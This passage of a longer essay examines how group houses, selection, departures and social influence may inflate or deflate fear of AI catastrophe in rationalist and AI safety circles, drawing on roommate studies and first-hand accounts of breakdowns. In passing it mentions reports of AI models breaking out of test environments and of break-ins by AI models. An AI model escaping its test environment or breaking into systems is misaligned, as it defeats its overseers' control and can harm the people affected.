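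Believing that AI may soon cause a catastrophe can weaken a person's other friendships. *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, Ellen Huet's 2023 report for Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a maths PhD student at Berkeley who began spending time with rationalists in 2013. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he left his degree, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends who weren't working to prevent it. He told Huet that thinking this way makes it hard to care about anything else. Losing touch with those friends would also have left him with fewer people who might have told him he was wrong.

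Members of these groups may also have personal reasons not to disagree. Suppose Owen works for an AI safety organisation, rents his room from a colleague and is dating someone on the same team. If he decided that the risk was one in 10,000, he would lose his reason for doing the job, and he might reasonably worry about the room and the relationship. He could keep quiet or avoid examining the question too closely. His housemates would then take his silence for agreement and count him as another person convinced by the case. The same pressure can favour optimism. In a house full of people who own shares in an AI company, it would be just as awkward to conclude that the company should close.

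Huet's report gives a harsher example of how trouble in one part of such a network can spread to the rest. She spoke to eight women who described sexual harassment and abuse in the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. One said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher who had abused her, she lost job offers and speaking invitations. That dispute was not about p(doom), but people who see colleagues lose opportunities this way may become more careful about other disagreements.

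### Roommates who did not choose each other

If everyone in a house is gloomy, living there may have made them gloomy, or gloomy people may have chosen to live together. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by studying American universities, many of which assign first-year students to share a room with a stranger.

Haeffel and Hames (2014), in *Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Can Be Contagious*, followed 103 pairs of randomly assigned roommates at a private university. They measured two habits of thought that make depression more likely. One is brooding, or dwelling on a bad mood and what it might imply. The other is reading a great deal into a setback, for example by blaming it on something permanent and concluding that you are worthless. The students filled in questionnaires within a month of arriving, and again three and six months later.

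Brooding passed from one roommate to the other. For each additional point in a roommate's starting score, a student's own score was about 0.17 points higher after three months and 0.16 points higher after six. Haeffel and Hames adjusted these estimates for the student's own starting score and for both roommates' depressive symptoms and recent stress. Students assigned a roommate who seldom brooded tended to brood less. A student's own starting score mattered more than twice as much as the roommate's.

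The second habit of thought did not spread to a statistically significant degree. A roommate's depressive symptoms at the start did not predict the student's later symptoms, but the roommate's brooding did. Students whose own brooding had increased in the first three months had nearly twice the depressive symptoms of the others at six months, particularly if they were under a lot of stress. Haeffel and Hames concluded that people catch a way of thinking, which may then make them depressed.

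If that is right, Owen has more to fear from a housemate who goes over the same bad feelings every evening than from one who is only sad. But the evidence is fairly fragile. Several of the main results were barely statistically significant, and the test of the full chain, from one student's brooding to the other's depressive symptoms, narrowly missed significance. Both roommates also had to volunteer, so the sample probably excludes pairs who couldn't stand each other.

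*Social Contagion of Mental Health* (Eisenberg, Golberstein and colleagues, 2013), a larger study, also used college roommate assignments but found no significant contagion of mental health overall. Happiness didn't spread, and there was only modest evidence that anxiety and depression did. Students were not avoiding roommates with poor mental health, and roommates generally saw a fair amount of each other, so a lack of contact does not explain the weak result.

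Eisenberg and colleagues also found that roommates grew closer when their mental health was already similar. A researcher who surveyed friends at the end of the year could easily mistake that similarity for influence. Hadah, in *Peer Effects in Adolescent Mental Health*, reports a far larger effect among adolescents and friends they had chosen. When the friends' mental health was one standard deviation worse, the adolescent's own was 0.67 standard deviations worse. Hadah tried to isolate influence by using the mental health of the friends' friends, whom the adolescent had not chosen. That helps, but friends of friends often go to the same school and live through the same events. The effect may also be larger because chosen friends matter more to adolescents than assigned roommates do to students.

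A later roommate study supports the idea that closeness matters. Quinn, Canevello and Crocker (2023), in *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes*, followed 245 pairs of roommates at three public universities. The roommates had not known each other before, but their assignment was not fully random because the universities placed some students partly by interests or academic record. The table shows how strongly roommates' depressive symptoms were linked at the end of each semester, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

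| When | All pairs | Pairs who felt close early on | Pairs who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of autumn | 0.12 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| End of spring | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

At the start of the year, roommates' symptoms were almost unrelated across all pairs, as one would expect of strangers. By the end of the autumn, students whose roommates had many symptoms scored about 3 points higher on a 60-point scale than students whose roommates had few.

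Quinn and colleagues call this contagion, but they compared both roommates' symptoms at the same moment. Two close friends who share a small room may both be miserable because of the same noisy neighbours. It would be better evidence of influence if one student's early symptoms predicted the roommate's later ones, but that relationship was much weaker. The correlation between a student's symptoms in the first weeks and the roommate's symptoms was 0.09 at the end of autumn, which was not statistically significant, and 0.01 at the end of spring. That fits the results of Haeffel and Hames, who did not find that depression itself spreads.

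Couples show a similar pattern to close roommates. According to *The Contagion of Psychopathology across Different Psychiatric Disorders*, one partner's depression predicts the other's over time, and more strongly in couples who confide in each other more. Couples choose each other and share most of their troubles, so this is weaker evidence of contagion than random assignment would provide. It still suggests that we are most affected by the moods of the people we would go to for comfort.

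None of these studies asked about fear of a particular event or about p(doom), so they are relevant to Owen's distress but hardly to his estimate. The students also had one assigned roommate each, while Owen has several housemates who work on the same subject and perhaps for the same employer. The research gives little reason to think that moving in with worried people makes the average person much more distressed. The effect could still be larger in houses of close friends, or for a few people whose distress an average would hide.

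Some AI safety fellowships house their participants together in Berkeley. A fellowship could test whether roommates affect each other's mood and p(doom) by assigning rooms at random and asking everyone about both on arrival and departure. The answers would also provide a before-and-after measurement of newcomers, which nobody seems to have made.

### Benton House

Mike Blume became less depressed and learned to program while living at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, although one would expect it to be a bad place for an anxious newcomer. Its purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists, and Brennan counts it among the community's "high-demand" groups, which ask a great deal of their members. Blume got himself out of bed there by thinking of the whole future. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

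Brennan asked interviewees what they had done all day. Those from groups that turned out well, like Benton House, described ordinary activities. One had learned to drive, got a first programming job and played calibration games, which train people to judge how sure they should be. Another wrote LessWrong posts, helped someone immigrate and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

Useful habits may pass between housemates as easily as bad moods. In Quinn and colleagues' study, roommates' grades correlated at about 0.2 in both semesters after controlling for test scores, and more strongly in pairs who felt close. A depressed person who moves in with people who get up and write code may start doing the same.

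Blume's recovery doesn't prove that the house caused it. People often make a big change when they are at their lowest, and many would have improved anyway. He also got new friends and a marketable skill, and both could have helped him even in a house where nobody had heard of AI risk.

### Groups that turned inward

Interviewees from the troubled groups, by contrast, told Brennan that they had spent their days discussing philosophy, psychology and social dynamics, often the group's own. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you meant to let your comrades down.

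Brennan's main conclusion is that groups did well when they worked towards something outside themselves and badly when they mostly discussed their members' minds. Members who are writing a program regularly find out that they were wrong, because the program doesn't run, but members discussing why somebody is secretly selfish have no comparable check. After five hours of talk, a small quarrel can feel vitally important and impossible to resolve, and members who fail to measure up feel ashamed.

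The same contrast appeared within groups. Leverage Research, an independent Bay Area organisation that set out to explain all of human psychology, contained many small teams. Those with an outside aim, such as launching a cryptocurrency, coped better than those that spent hours analysing one another. At Black Lotus, a Burning Man festival camp, several people accused the leader of serious abuse. One member had been stuck in a dead-end job until the camp put him in charge of construction, where he ran a team of a dozen people and felt capable for the first time.

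The second element in Brennan's account is isolation. Researchers at Leverage lived together, at first to save money. The organisation came to handle their meals, transport and even their post, so some felt helpless when they left. Outsiders can make isolation worse without meaning to. Members of unpopular groups went to fewer parties because they ended up defending their work there.

Isolation can also distort the evidence a person receives. When a follower objected to something the Black Lotus leader had done, the leader would ask several other followers about it. Even if three of them thought he was in the wrong, he could send the fourth to talk to the objector. An objector with no friends outside the group to ask would hear only the opinion in the leader's favour and have no way of knowing about the three against. Something similar can happen in a group house without anyone intending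 it, if the housemate who thinks AI risk is overblown finds the topic boring and goes to bed early instead of discussing it.

The third factor is whether members can afford to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that some members have very good experiences in organisations where others have very bad ones. She thinks a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. A programmer with savings can treat a year in a strange house as an interesting experience, but someone with nowhere else to sleep has to find a way to stay.

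Brennan describes fear of AI mainly in people who expect extinction soon and want to help prevent it but lack the skills. Some attach themselves to any project that looks useful. Others try to repair themselves because they believe that only their procrastination or trauma keeps them from helping to save the world. This makes the long conversations about psychology feel urgent. Belief in high stakes can also make trivial failings feel like moral catastrophes. One interviewee said that if every action has great meaning, people can become obsessed with whether they are bad.

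Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the groups' beliefs caused the damage and that isolation only made it worse. The Zizians, a small group linked to six violent deaths, are the clearest example. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, but attributes the violence mainly to an obscure theory that you should always escalate when threatened. Fear of AI was only one element among the Zizians and at Leverage, where some researchers came to believe that they could harm each other by occult means.

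As an insider, Brennan got people to talk who might have refused a reporter. But the article is based on ten interviews with people connected to these groups and some conversations about the community's early days, and Brennan knew how each group had ended before asking what it had been like. Long talks about feelings may also be a symptom of trouble that began elsewhere, since a house where two people have stopped speaking will need them. Brennan also says that most groups who sit around with the curtains drawn discussing the mind only waste their time. So even if most of the disasters happened in inward-looking houses, an inward-looking house is a weak predictor of disaster.

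The practical advice takes little enough effort to be worth following anyway. Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having several friends who aren't rationalists. It is also worth checking an argument yourself, or asking someone outside the group whom no member introduced to you, before believing something because everyone else seems to. That last condition would exclude most of the people a newcomer in Berkeley knows.

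### Jessica Taylor's account

The fullest first-hand account of a breakdown in these circles comes from Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who wrote about short timelines spreading in 2017. She turned down Google to join MIRI in 2015, at lower pay, because she thought the work mattered more. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, posted in October 2021, she says she found the research great fun at first and met many of her current friends through the community.

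Her work and private life gradually merged. She spent most of her social time within the community, much of it on "debugging", in which people examine each other's motives and mental blocks to fix them. One of her most important friendships, with a housemate, formed around their interest in debugging. She and others grew distant from family and old friends, who didn't understand why the work seemed so important. Meanwhile, she felt more and more responsible for solving the problem of AI because she kept noticing ways other people's efforts would not be enough.

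In October 2017 she had what she calls a psychotic break. She came to believe she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months.

Taylor names several causes. She had taken psychedelics as part of what she calls an overly ambitious attempt to fix many deep problems at once. She had lost days of sleep and feared that colleagues would think her crazy. People who tried to help mostly made things worse. She also blames the secrecy at work. She suggests it was unsurprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy the world, after more than a year of being encouraged to think that even a blog post could. Huet reports that Taylor's job sometimes involved imagining how an AI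 might torture people.

So fear of AI influenced what Taylor believed during her breakdown, and her workplace helped shape that fear. Neither she nor anyone else can know whether she would have broken down without the psychedelics or without the job. She does not treat MIRI as uniquely harmful. She thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health, and says she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

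People who had been there corrected some details, and Taylor added several of their corrections to her post. According to the post, a CFAR instructor had agreed that the aim was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, replied that this was some people's plan, but that those who didn't change themselves were usually accepted. Nate Soares objected to Taylor's description of a MIRI plan in which a small group would use AI to take control of the world. He said it was one example of a plan, and the group need not be MIRI.

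The sharpest disagreement was about the cause. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, replied to Taylor's post that most of the people she described had ties to a circle around a former head of MIRI. By his account, that circle taught people to distrust ordinary society, including MIRI, and sometimes encouraged them to take psychedelics. He thought MIRI had been right to worry about Taylor and, as he read her account, to steer her towards ordinary medical care.

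Alexander later added a correction after the man disputed his account. The two now agreed only that several related breakdowns had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, and that the man might not have been a central member of that group. In her reply, Taylor said that whether he had caused the breakdowns depended on how strongly people can influence each other's minds, which she was unsure about. If such influence is usually weak, he was unlikely to have caused them through occasional conversations. If it can be strong, the claim about him was plausible, but so, to some degree, were the strange ideas about mental influence at Leverage. Someone else who had been through psychosis in the same circle mainly blamed their own drug use.

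Both explanations involve a small group of people who saw a lot of each other and distrusted outsiders. Taylor thinks the harmful group was in and around her workplace, while Alexander thinks it was among the workplace's critics. If Alexander is right, the breakdowns would be weak evidence of how working on AI risk affects people, but they would still suggest that it is risky to join a close group that has an explanation for why everyone outside it is wrong.

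### How common such cases are

Brennan's interviews and Taylor's post are good evidence that worry about AI can lead, through a small and intense circle, to serious harm. One well-documented case is enough to show that. We can't estimate how many newcomers this happens to, because nobody has counted the people who lived in similar circles and came to no harm.

Taylor mentions at least three people besides herself, in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR, who went into psychiatric institutions. In American government surveys, roughly 1% of adults report an overnight psychiatric stay in the past year. At that rate, you would expect about four such stays over two years in a group of 200 people, and about one in a group of 50. The circle had no membership list, and Taylor and Alexander could not agree on which group the people in question belonged to. Taylor adds that for every breakdown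 people hear about, many others suffer without anyone knowing until they choose to speak.

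## Who joins and who leaves

A community can be more frightened of AI than the public even if joining it made nobody more frightened. Suppose 1,000 people hear about AI risk, and those who take it more seriously are more likely to join an AI safety group:

| P(doom) | People | Share who join | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The thousand people have an average p(doom) of about 5%, while the 43 who join average 27%, even though nobody has changed their mind. This is selection, the main alternative to social influence as an explanation for the high estimates in these communities. Selection can also happen through departures, if the people who leave are less worried than those who stay.

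### Who joins

Some of the sorting happens before anyone goes to a meetup. The case for AI catastrophe is long, and someone who finds the first essay silly will seldom read a second. If half the readers give up after each of five essays, only about 3% finish, and most of those will think the case is good. Nearly everyone who has studied the arguments would then be worried, but this could happen even if the case were weak. That is why Priya, the invented newcomer, gave a worried researcher's opinion a likelihood ratio of only 2.

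It is less clear whether anxious people are more likely to join, because survey results conflict. In *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) analysed 2018 data from about 1,500 effective altruists, who rated how well descriptions such as "anxious, easily upset" fitted them. Men in the movement scored modestly lower on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, than men of similar age in the general population. If you picked one man in his twenties from each group at random, the effective altruist would be less neurotic about 60% of the time.

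Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported the opposite. About 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, also questioned about 250 effective altruists, and they scored higher too. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety, but the work could also have made the researchers more anxious. The comparison is also doubtful, because Sleegers and Moss noticed that the "general population" sample seemed to come entirely from Brazil. Their own comparison is better, but it covers effective altruists in general, many of whom work on poverty or animal welfare and may seldom think about AI.

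A reader of Sleegers and Moss's results suggested that anxious people might stay away from effective altruism partly because many of its jobs depend on short-term grants, which are hard on people who worry a lot. The reader compared the movement to air traffic control, which is stressful but probably doesn't attract nervous people. Moss replied that the low scores could mean either that the movement attracts calm people or that it loses anxious ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people over several years and record who dropped out.

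Surveys about mental health have had worse results. In the *2023 EA mental health and productivity survey results*, over a quarter of roughly 190 respondents had been diagnosed with depression, an anxiety disorder or ADHD, or thought they had one of these. In a similar survey in 2019, 45% of respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder, compared with national rates of at most about 25% in the comparison countries. However, people with mental health problems are more likely to answer such surveys, so the 2019 results could not show whether the movement or the survey had attracted them.

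*Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives more weight to a larger general survey from 2022. Most respondents to that survey said that involvement in effective altruism had been neutral or good for their mental health, and newer members reported slightly more improvement than others. The team notes that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and that it knows of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement.

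None of these surveys measured how anxious people were before they joined, so the claim that anxious people are more likely to join rests mostly on accounts such as Brennan's, of people with serious problems who hoped that better thinking would solve them. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so anyone could at least compare newcomers with longer-standing members. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been in the field for two years or more. If newcomers were as neurotic as the rest, that would suggest that people arrive anxious, unless many of the most anxious had already left.

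### Who leaves

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, described how departures could make a group more extreme. He took the name from a method physicists use to cool a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape from the trap and take more than their share of the energy with them, so the atoms left behind are colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that when something shakes a group's faith, the members who already had doubts leave first, and the average belief among the rest becomes stronger. (One reader suggested calling it evaporative heating, since it is the cooler heads who leave.)

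Suppose the ten members of an AI safety discussion group have p(doom)s of 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 80 and 80%. The average is 31%. Then the four members with the lowest estimates leave, perhaps because they find the others overwrought. The average of the remaining six is about 47%, and the median has doubled from 20% to 40%, though no one has changed their mind. Anyone who joins now will meet no one with an estimate below 20%.

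The six will then continue their discussions without the four sceptics' arguments, so group polarization may raise their estimates further. Yudkowsky gives the example of the novelist Ayn Rand's followers, who split after learning of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Many followed Branden, and those who stayed with Rand were her firmest believers and perhaps some undecided people, who from then on heard only one side.

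Departures can also make a group less extreme. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled an idea from the 1990s that Swedes are so peaceable today because the fiercest Vikings emigrated. If the two members at 80% in the example group leave because fear has worn them down, and the sceptics stay, the average falls to about 19%. If those two and the four sceptics all leave, the average is 30%, almost where it began, although only four of the ten members remain. A community's average p(doom) could therefore stay steady from one survey to the next while many people with high and low estimates left.

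Surveys of current members also miss the distress of people who left because they were miserable, whatever those people's estimates of the risk. This would make the community look better for people's mental health than it is. But if calm members leave because talk of doom bores them, those who remain will look more distressed than the typical person who joined.

Some of the evidence behind Yudkowsky's essay has not held up. He set out to explain why cults often come back stronger after a prophecy fails, and cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a small group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. According to the book, the group believed more strongly and started recruiting after the flood did not come. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to show that the group had been recruiting well before the predicted date,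 and that it soon gave up its beliefs and dissolved. Later studies of other failed prophecies mostly found that they weakened groups. Kelly adds that surviving cults are easier to study than defunct ones, a selection effect that may have led scholars to overestimate how many survive.

Kelly's findings don't affect the arithmetic of the ten-person example, but they make it less likely that groups usually harden after a shock. Yudkowsky also cited his own experience of an email list where a small left-wing faction insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. This is probably closer to how a forum loses moderates, because people can drift away without telling anyone.

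It's unclear whether members with low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe leave AI safety circles sooner. Someone who puts the risk at 5% still has a strong reason to work on it. But someone whose estimate falls from 5% to 0.1% may change jobs, and former colleagues might never learn why. Posts on LessWrong are public and dated, so researchers could check whether users who state a low p(doom) stop writing there sooner than others.

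Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. If a forum has one famous member who disagrees with everything, a person with a milder disagreement won't stand out. A reader thought this could backfire, because others may keep quiet to avoid resembling the famous dissenter. The reader suggested that having several dissenters might be better. Yudkowsky also warned that his theory of moderation might not have served him well in practice.

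### Habryka's theory of how groups become extreme

Evaporative cooling is also part of Oliver Habryka's 2023 theory that people in these communities go to extremes mainly because they want to fit in. He proposed it to explain some of the worst episodes connected with them, including Leverage, the Zizians and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after taking billions of dollars of its customers' money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. The theory was Habryka's leading guess, though he gave it no more than a 50% chance of being right.

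In Habryka's account, the process begins with a fairly normal group that admires some demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible. Members gain respect by living up to it. If they feel insecure about their place, or are competing for something scarce, they try to outdo one another's displays of devotion. Those who don't want to keep up leave, which raises the standard for everyone else, and the competition starts again. Habryka believes the wrong group could push about 90% of people into extreme beliefs or behaviour in this way.

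He also thinks some features of these communities make the process more likely. They attract people who feel unwelcome elsewhere, such as atheists from religious towns, and so have more to lose if the group rejects them. Members also tend to be very ambitious and somewhat cut off from the rest of society. For protection, he recommends belonging to more than one group and avoiding groups where anyone who falls short suddenly loses all their status.

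Habryka was writing about fraud and violence, but a milder version of the same process could plausibly occur in a group whose standard is taking AI risk seriously. Members would show devotion by giving high estimates of the risk, working long hours or looking worried. A relaxed person who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% would feel out of place and leave.

According to Habryka, members follow what they think others believe the group's standard is, so a group can enforce a standard that few members privately accept. The AE Studio surveys offer some support for this. Most alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress before it arrived. Effective altruists rated AI risk 3.8 out of 5 for its promise as a cause, but predicted that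 others would rate it 4.4. A newcomer who tried to match the prevailing view but misjudged it as these respondents did would end up more alarmed than the typical member. However, AE Studio recruited through forum posts, so the respondents may have been unusual and their predictions correct for the wider community.

Some readers of Habryka's post put more weight on personality. One suggested that certain people are, in effect, looking for something to go crazy about, and that the community attracts them because the claim that AI will probably kill everyone is well suited to this. Other people hear the same claim and either do something useful or ignore it. On this view, the troubled members would have got into trouble elsewhere.

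Another reader blamed Bankman-Fried's fraud on taking ideas seriously. Bankman-Fried had publicly defended repeated double-or-nothing bets that would almost certainly end in ruin, and the reader thought he had acted on his theory. Yudkowsky's essays had also convinced the reader, who had given MIRI a six-figure sum with little result. People who come mainly for the company, like churchgoers who don't much care about doctrine, seemed saner to this reader. Critics answered that the fraud made no sense even by Bankman-Fried's own theory, and that reckless people often invent theories to justify what they already want to do.

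These theories make different predictions about Owen, who lives with anxious housemates and lies awake at night. If he is predisposed to spirals of this kind, he would probably have lain awake over something else in another house. If the ideas are to blame, he would have slept just as badly after reading about AI on his own. If he is trying to fit in with his housemates, he should feel better after moving out. All three could be partly true, and we can't observe how he would have slept that year in a different house.

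### Why similarity looks like influence

Researchers who follow thousands of people face the same problem as Owen. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) give the example of Ian, whose friend Joey jumps off a bridge. Ian might jump too because Joey inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge they are both standing on is collapsing.

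Homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they later do, observation alone generally cannot separate influence from homophily. A friend's past behaviour is a clue to the friend's traits and, because friends are alike, to your own. Those traits affect what you do next, so your friend's past behaviour predicts your future behaviour even if the friend has no effect on you.

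Measuring people before and after they join does not solve this. Suppose every newcomer arrives in Berkeley with a p(doom) of 5%. Half of them find long theoretical arguments persuasive and will reach 30% within a year wherever they live, while the others will stay at 5%. Their potential housemates arrived a year earlier with the same mix of the two types, so half are already at 30%. Since people like living with others who think as they do, 80% of newcomers choose a housemate of their own type.

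| Housemate's p(doom) | Newcomers' average on arrival | Newcomers' average a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% |

Housemates have no influence in this example, even though a worried housemate appears to add 15 percentage points. Comparing people who joined a community with people who read the same essays alone would have the same problem, since those who chose to join may have been about to become more worried anyway.

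One-sided friendships can appear to show influence where there is none. Suppose Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann, and Bob's behaviour predicts Ann's more strongly than hers predicts his. Some researchers had hoped to avoid the problem by treating this difference as a sign that Bob influences Ann. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another, and still found a difference in that direction in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

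Friends may also change together because the same event affects them both. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. Two housemates who both become more worried in the same month may have influenced each other, or they may both have read that AI models had broken out of their test environments.

Influence can also be mistaken for personality. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people started with random choices and then copied their friends, who tended to share a fixed trait with them. The trait soon predicted the choice, although it had no effect on what anyone chose. Later in the same run, the association reversed. So if a survey found that mathematicians had higher p(doom)s than biologists, a high estimate might have spread among friends who happened to be mathematicians. The survey would not prove that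 mathematicians are better at following the arguments, or more easily taken in by them.

This limits what anyone can learn from members' before-and-after stories. Someone who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% when they moved to Berkeley and at 50% a year later can't tell from that experience whether their estimate would have risen as much in Ohio. The desire to move may have been an early sign of growing worry. The same limit applies to happier stories, such as Mike Blume's recovery at Benton House. It also applies to stories of becoming calmer after leaving the community, since those people may have left because they were already losing interest. These stories can still suggest what to test, and a detailed one may make some explanations more plausible than others. Shalizi and Thomas's proof also doesn't show that influence is weak, since housemates could have a large effect that this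 sort of evidence can't isolate.

In principle, researchers could measure every trait that affects both friendship and belief, though Shalizi and Thomas call this "Utopian". Random assignment avoids the problem, which is why studies of college roommates are useful. Shalizi and Thomas also mention an alternative by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis, who tested whether losing a wife makes a man more likely to die. They compared the death of a current wife with the death of an ex-wife, who presumably resembled the man about as much but no longer shared his life. Only a current wife's death seemed to raise the man's risk. A researcher could use the same approach to compare a newcomer's housemates with people who had planned to move into the same house but went elsewhere at the last minute.

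AI safety fellowships could run a more direct test, because they often have more good applicants than places. A fellowship could use a lottery to choose among borderline applicants, then ask all of them about their p(doom) and mood a year later. Any difference beyond chance between those who won a place and those who didn't would be an effect of the fellowship, but the test couldn't separate the effect of the teaching from the influence of the other fellows.

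## Whether the community exaggerates the risk or outsiders play it down

A community that fears AI more than the public does may be exaggerating the danger, or the public may be playing it down. The gap alone doesn't show which. People who say the community amplifies fear usually take the public, or less worried experts, as the standard, and they seldom defend that choice.

### Amplified relative to what?

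The sociologist Arie Rip raised this problem in 1988, the year Kasperson and colleagues published their framework. To show that people have amplified a risk, you need to know how worried they should have been, and the framework provides no such baseline. *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post that takes up Rip's objection, gives the example of researchers who count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter. They can see whether the number has gone up, but not how many mentions are too many. The post's author has a partner, a statistician, who is the more nervous flyer, and the framework can't show whether she amplifies the danger or the author attenuates it.

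When the true size of a risk is unknown, people usually rely on expert opinion. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) starts from events that technical experts consider fairly minor but that alarm the public. Relying on experts works tolerably well when they agree, but they disagree about AI extinction. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts two estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while a panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

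Priya, the invented newcomer, reached an estimate of 14% after reading the arguments and talking to one researcher. Her odds are eight times too high by the panel's standard and about half what they should be by Amodei's. Whether she has amplified or attenuated the risk therefore depends on which experts she is compared with.

More discussion may not settle who is right. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A month later, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discussed that summer's break-ins by AI models and still thought the pessimists were wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard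 to find a middle ground between their view and that of the AI 2027 scenario, and that people committed to one worldview find it hard even to understand the other.

Rip's objection has less force against complaints about how people reach their estimates. Counting one writer's opinion five times is a mistake whether the true risk is 1% or 90%. Priya could make that mistake and still underestimate the risk.

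### Grenfell Tower

Attenuation, the weakening of a warning as people pass it on, can be deadly. The Hutton post gives the example of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017. Cladding panels of the type later fixed to the tower had burned violently in a large-scale test in 2001, but the government did not publish the results. After a fire in another London tower block killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked the government to review its fire safety guidance, but it had not finished by 2017. A residents' group wrote in November 2016 that only a catastrophe would expose how badly their landlord ran the building.

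A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that manufacturers had misled buyers about their products and that officials had known enough to act. In the framework's terms, several successive amplification stations had weakened the warning or not passed it on.

The residents were right to be alarmed, although their complaints were mostly about the landlord rather than the cladding. Someone who checked their reasons one by one might have found them unconvincing and concluded that the building was safe.

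People didn't agree that the risk at Grenfell had been overlooked until after the fire, and after an extinction nobody would be left to reach such an agreement. Grenfell shows that institutions can ignore a real danger, but it doesn't show how often they do, because we remember the warnings that came before disasters and forget the ones about buildings that never burned.

### How outsiders might play down the risk

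Some outsiders play down the risk by ridiculing it. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists worried about extinction and activists opposed to data centres seemed so disconnected. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound impressive. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, told Fortune readers that everyone promoting the story of humanity's death had something to sell.

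A newcomer learns from laughter what is safe to say in the room, but laughter is not an argument about AI. People also laugh at ideas that deserve it, so ridicule is not evidence that the community is right.

People who are far from the technology might also be complacent, since it is hard to fear something you have never seen do anything frightening. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters that finished in early June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain explains this gap by arguing that a danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives.

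Surveys don't clearly show that people closer to the technology are more afraid, as we would expect if distance from it fully explained why outsiders worry less. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. YouGov (2025) found that people who used AI at least weekly were much more optimistic than others about its effect on society, though people who like AI are presumably more likely to use it.

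Neither survey provides much information about the people closest to the most advanced systems. Very few people who have worked in technology have used unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which are the models that most worry staff at those companies. Outsiders may be calm partly because the companies have not shown them the evidence.

Fear of losing credibility could have a similar effect. If people hold back from saying that AI might cause human extinction, everyone will underestimate how many others are worried. A search found no study that measured this loss of credibility, but Wennerberg describes a bind that would produce it, in which listeners can dismiss people who warn calmly as insincere and people who sound frightened as unstable. AI safety researchers discuss extinction in such dry, careful language that outsiders doubt they believe it, because most people who expected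 a 10 to 50% chance of extinction next year would be distraught. Members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, plainly believe it, but Wennerberg thinks they seem to have been driven a little mad.

### The same mechanisms in groups that dismiss the risk

Every mechanism that could make rationalists too worried could also make another group too calm.

| Mechanism | In a group that fears AI | In a group that dismisses the fear |
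|---|---|---|
| Retelling | Hedges drop out of a warning | "5%" becomes "unlikely", then "nothing to worry about" |
| Double counting | Friends repeat one pessimist | Colleagues repeat one famous sceptic |
| Polarization | Members share arguments for doom | Members share reasons why doom is silly |
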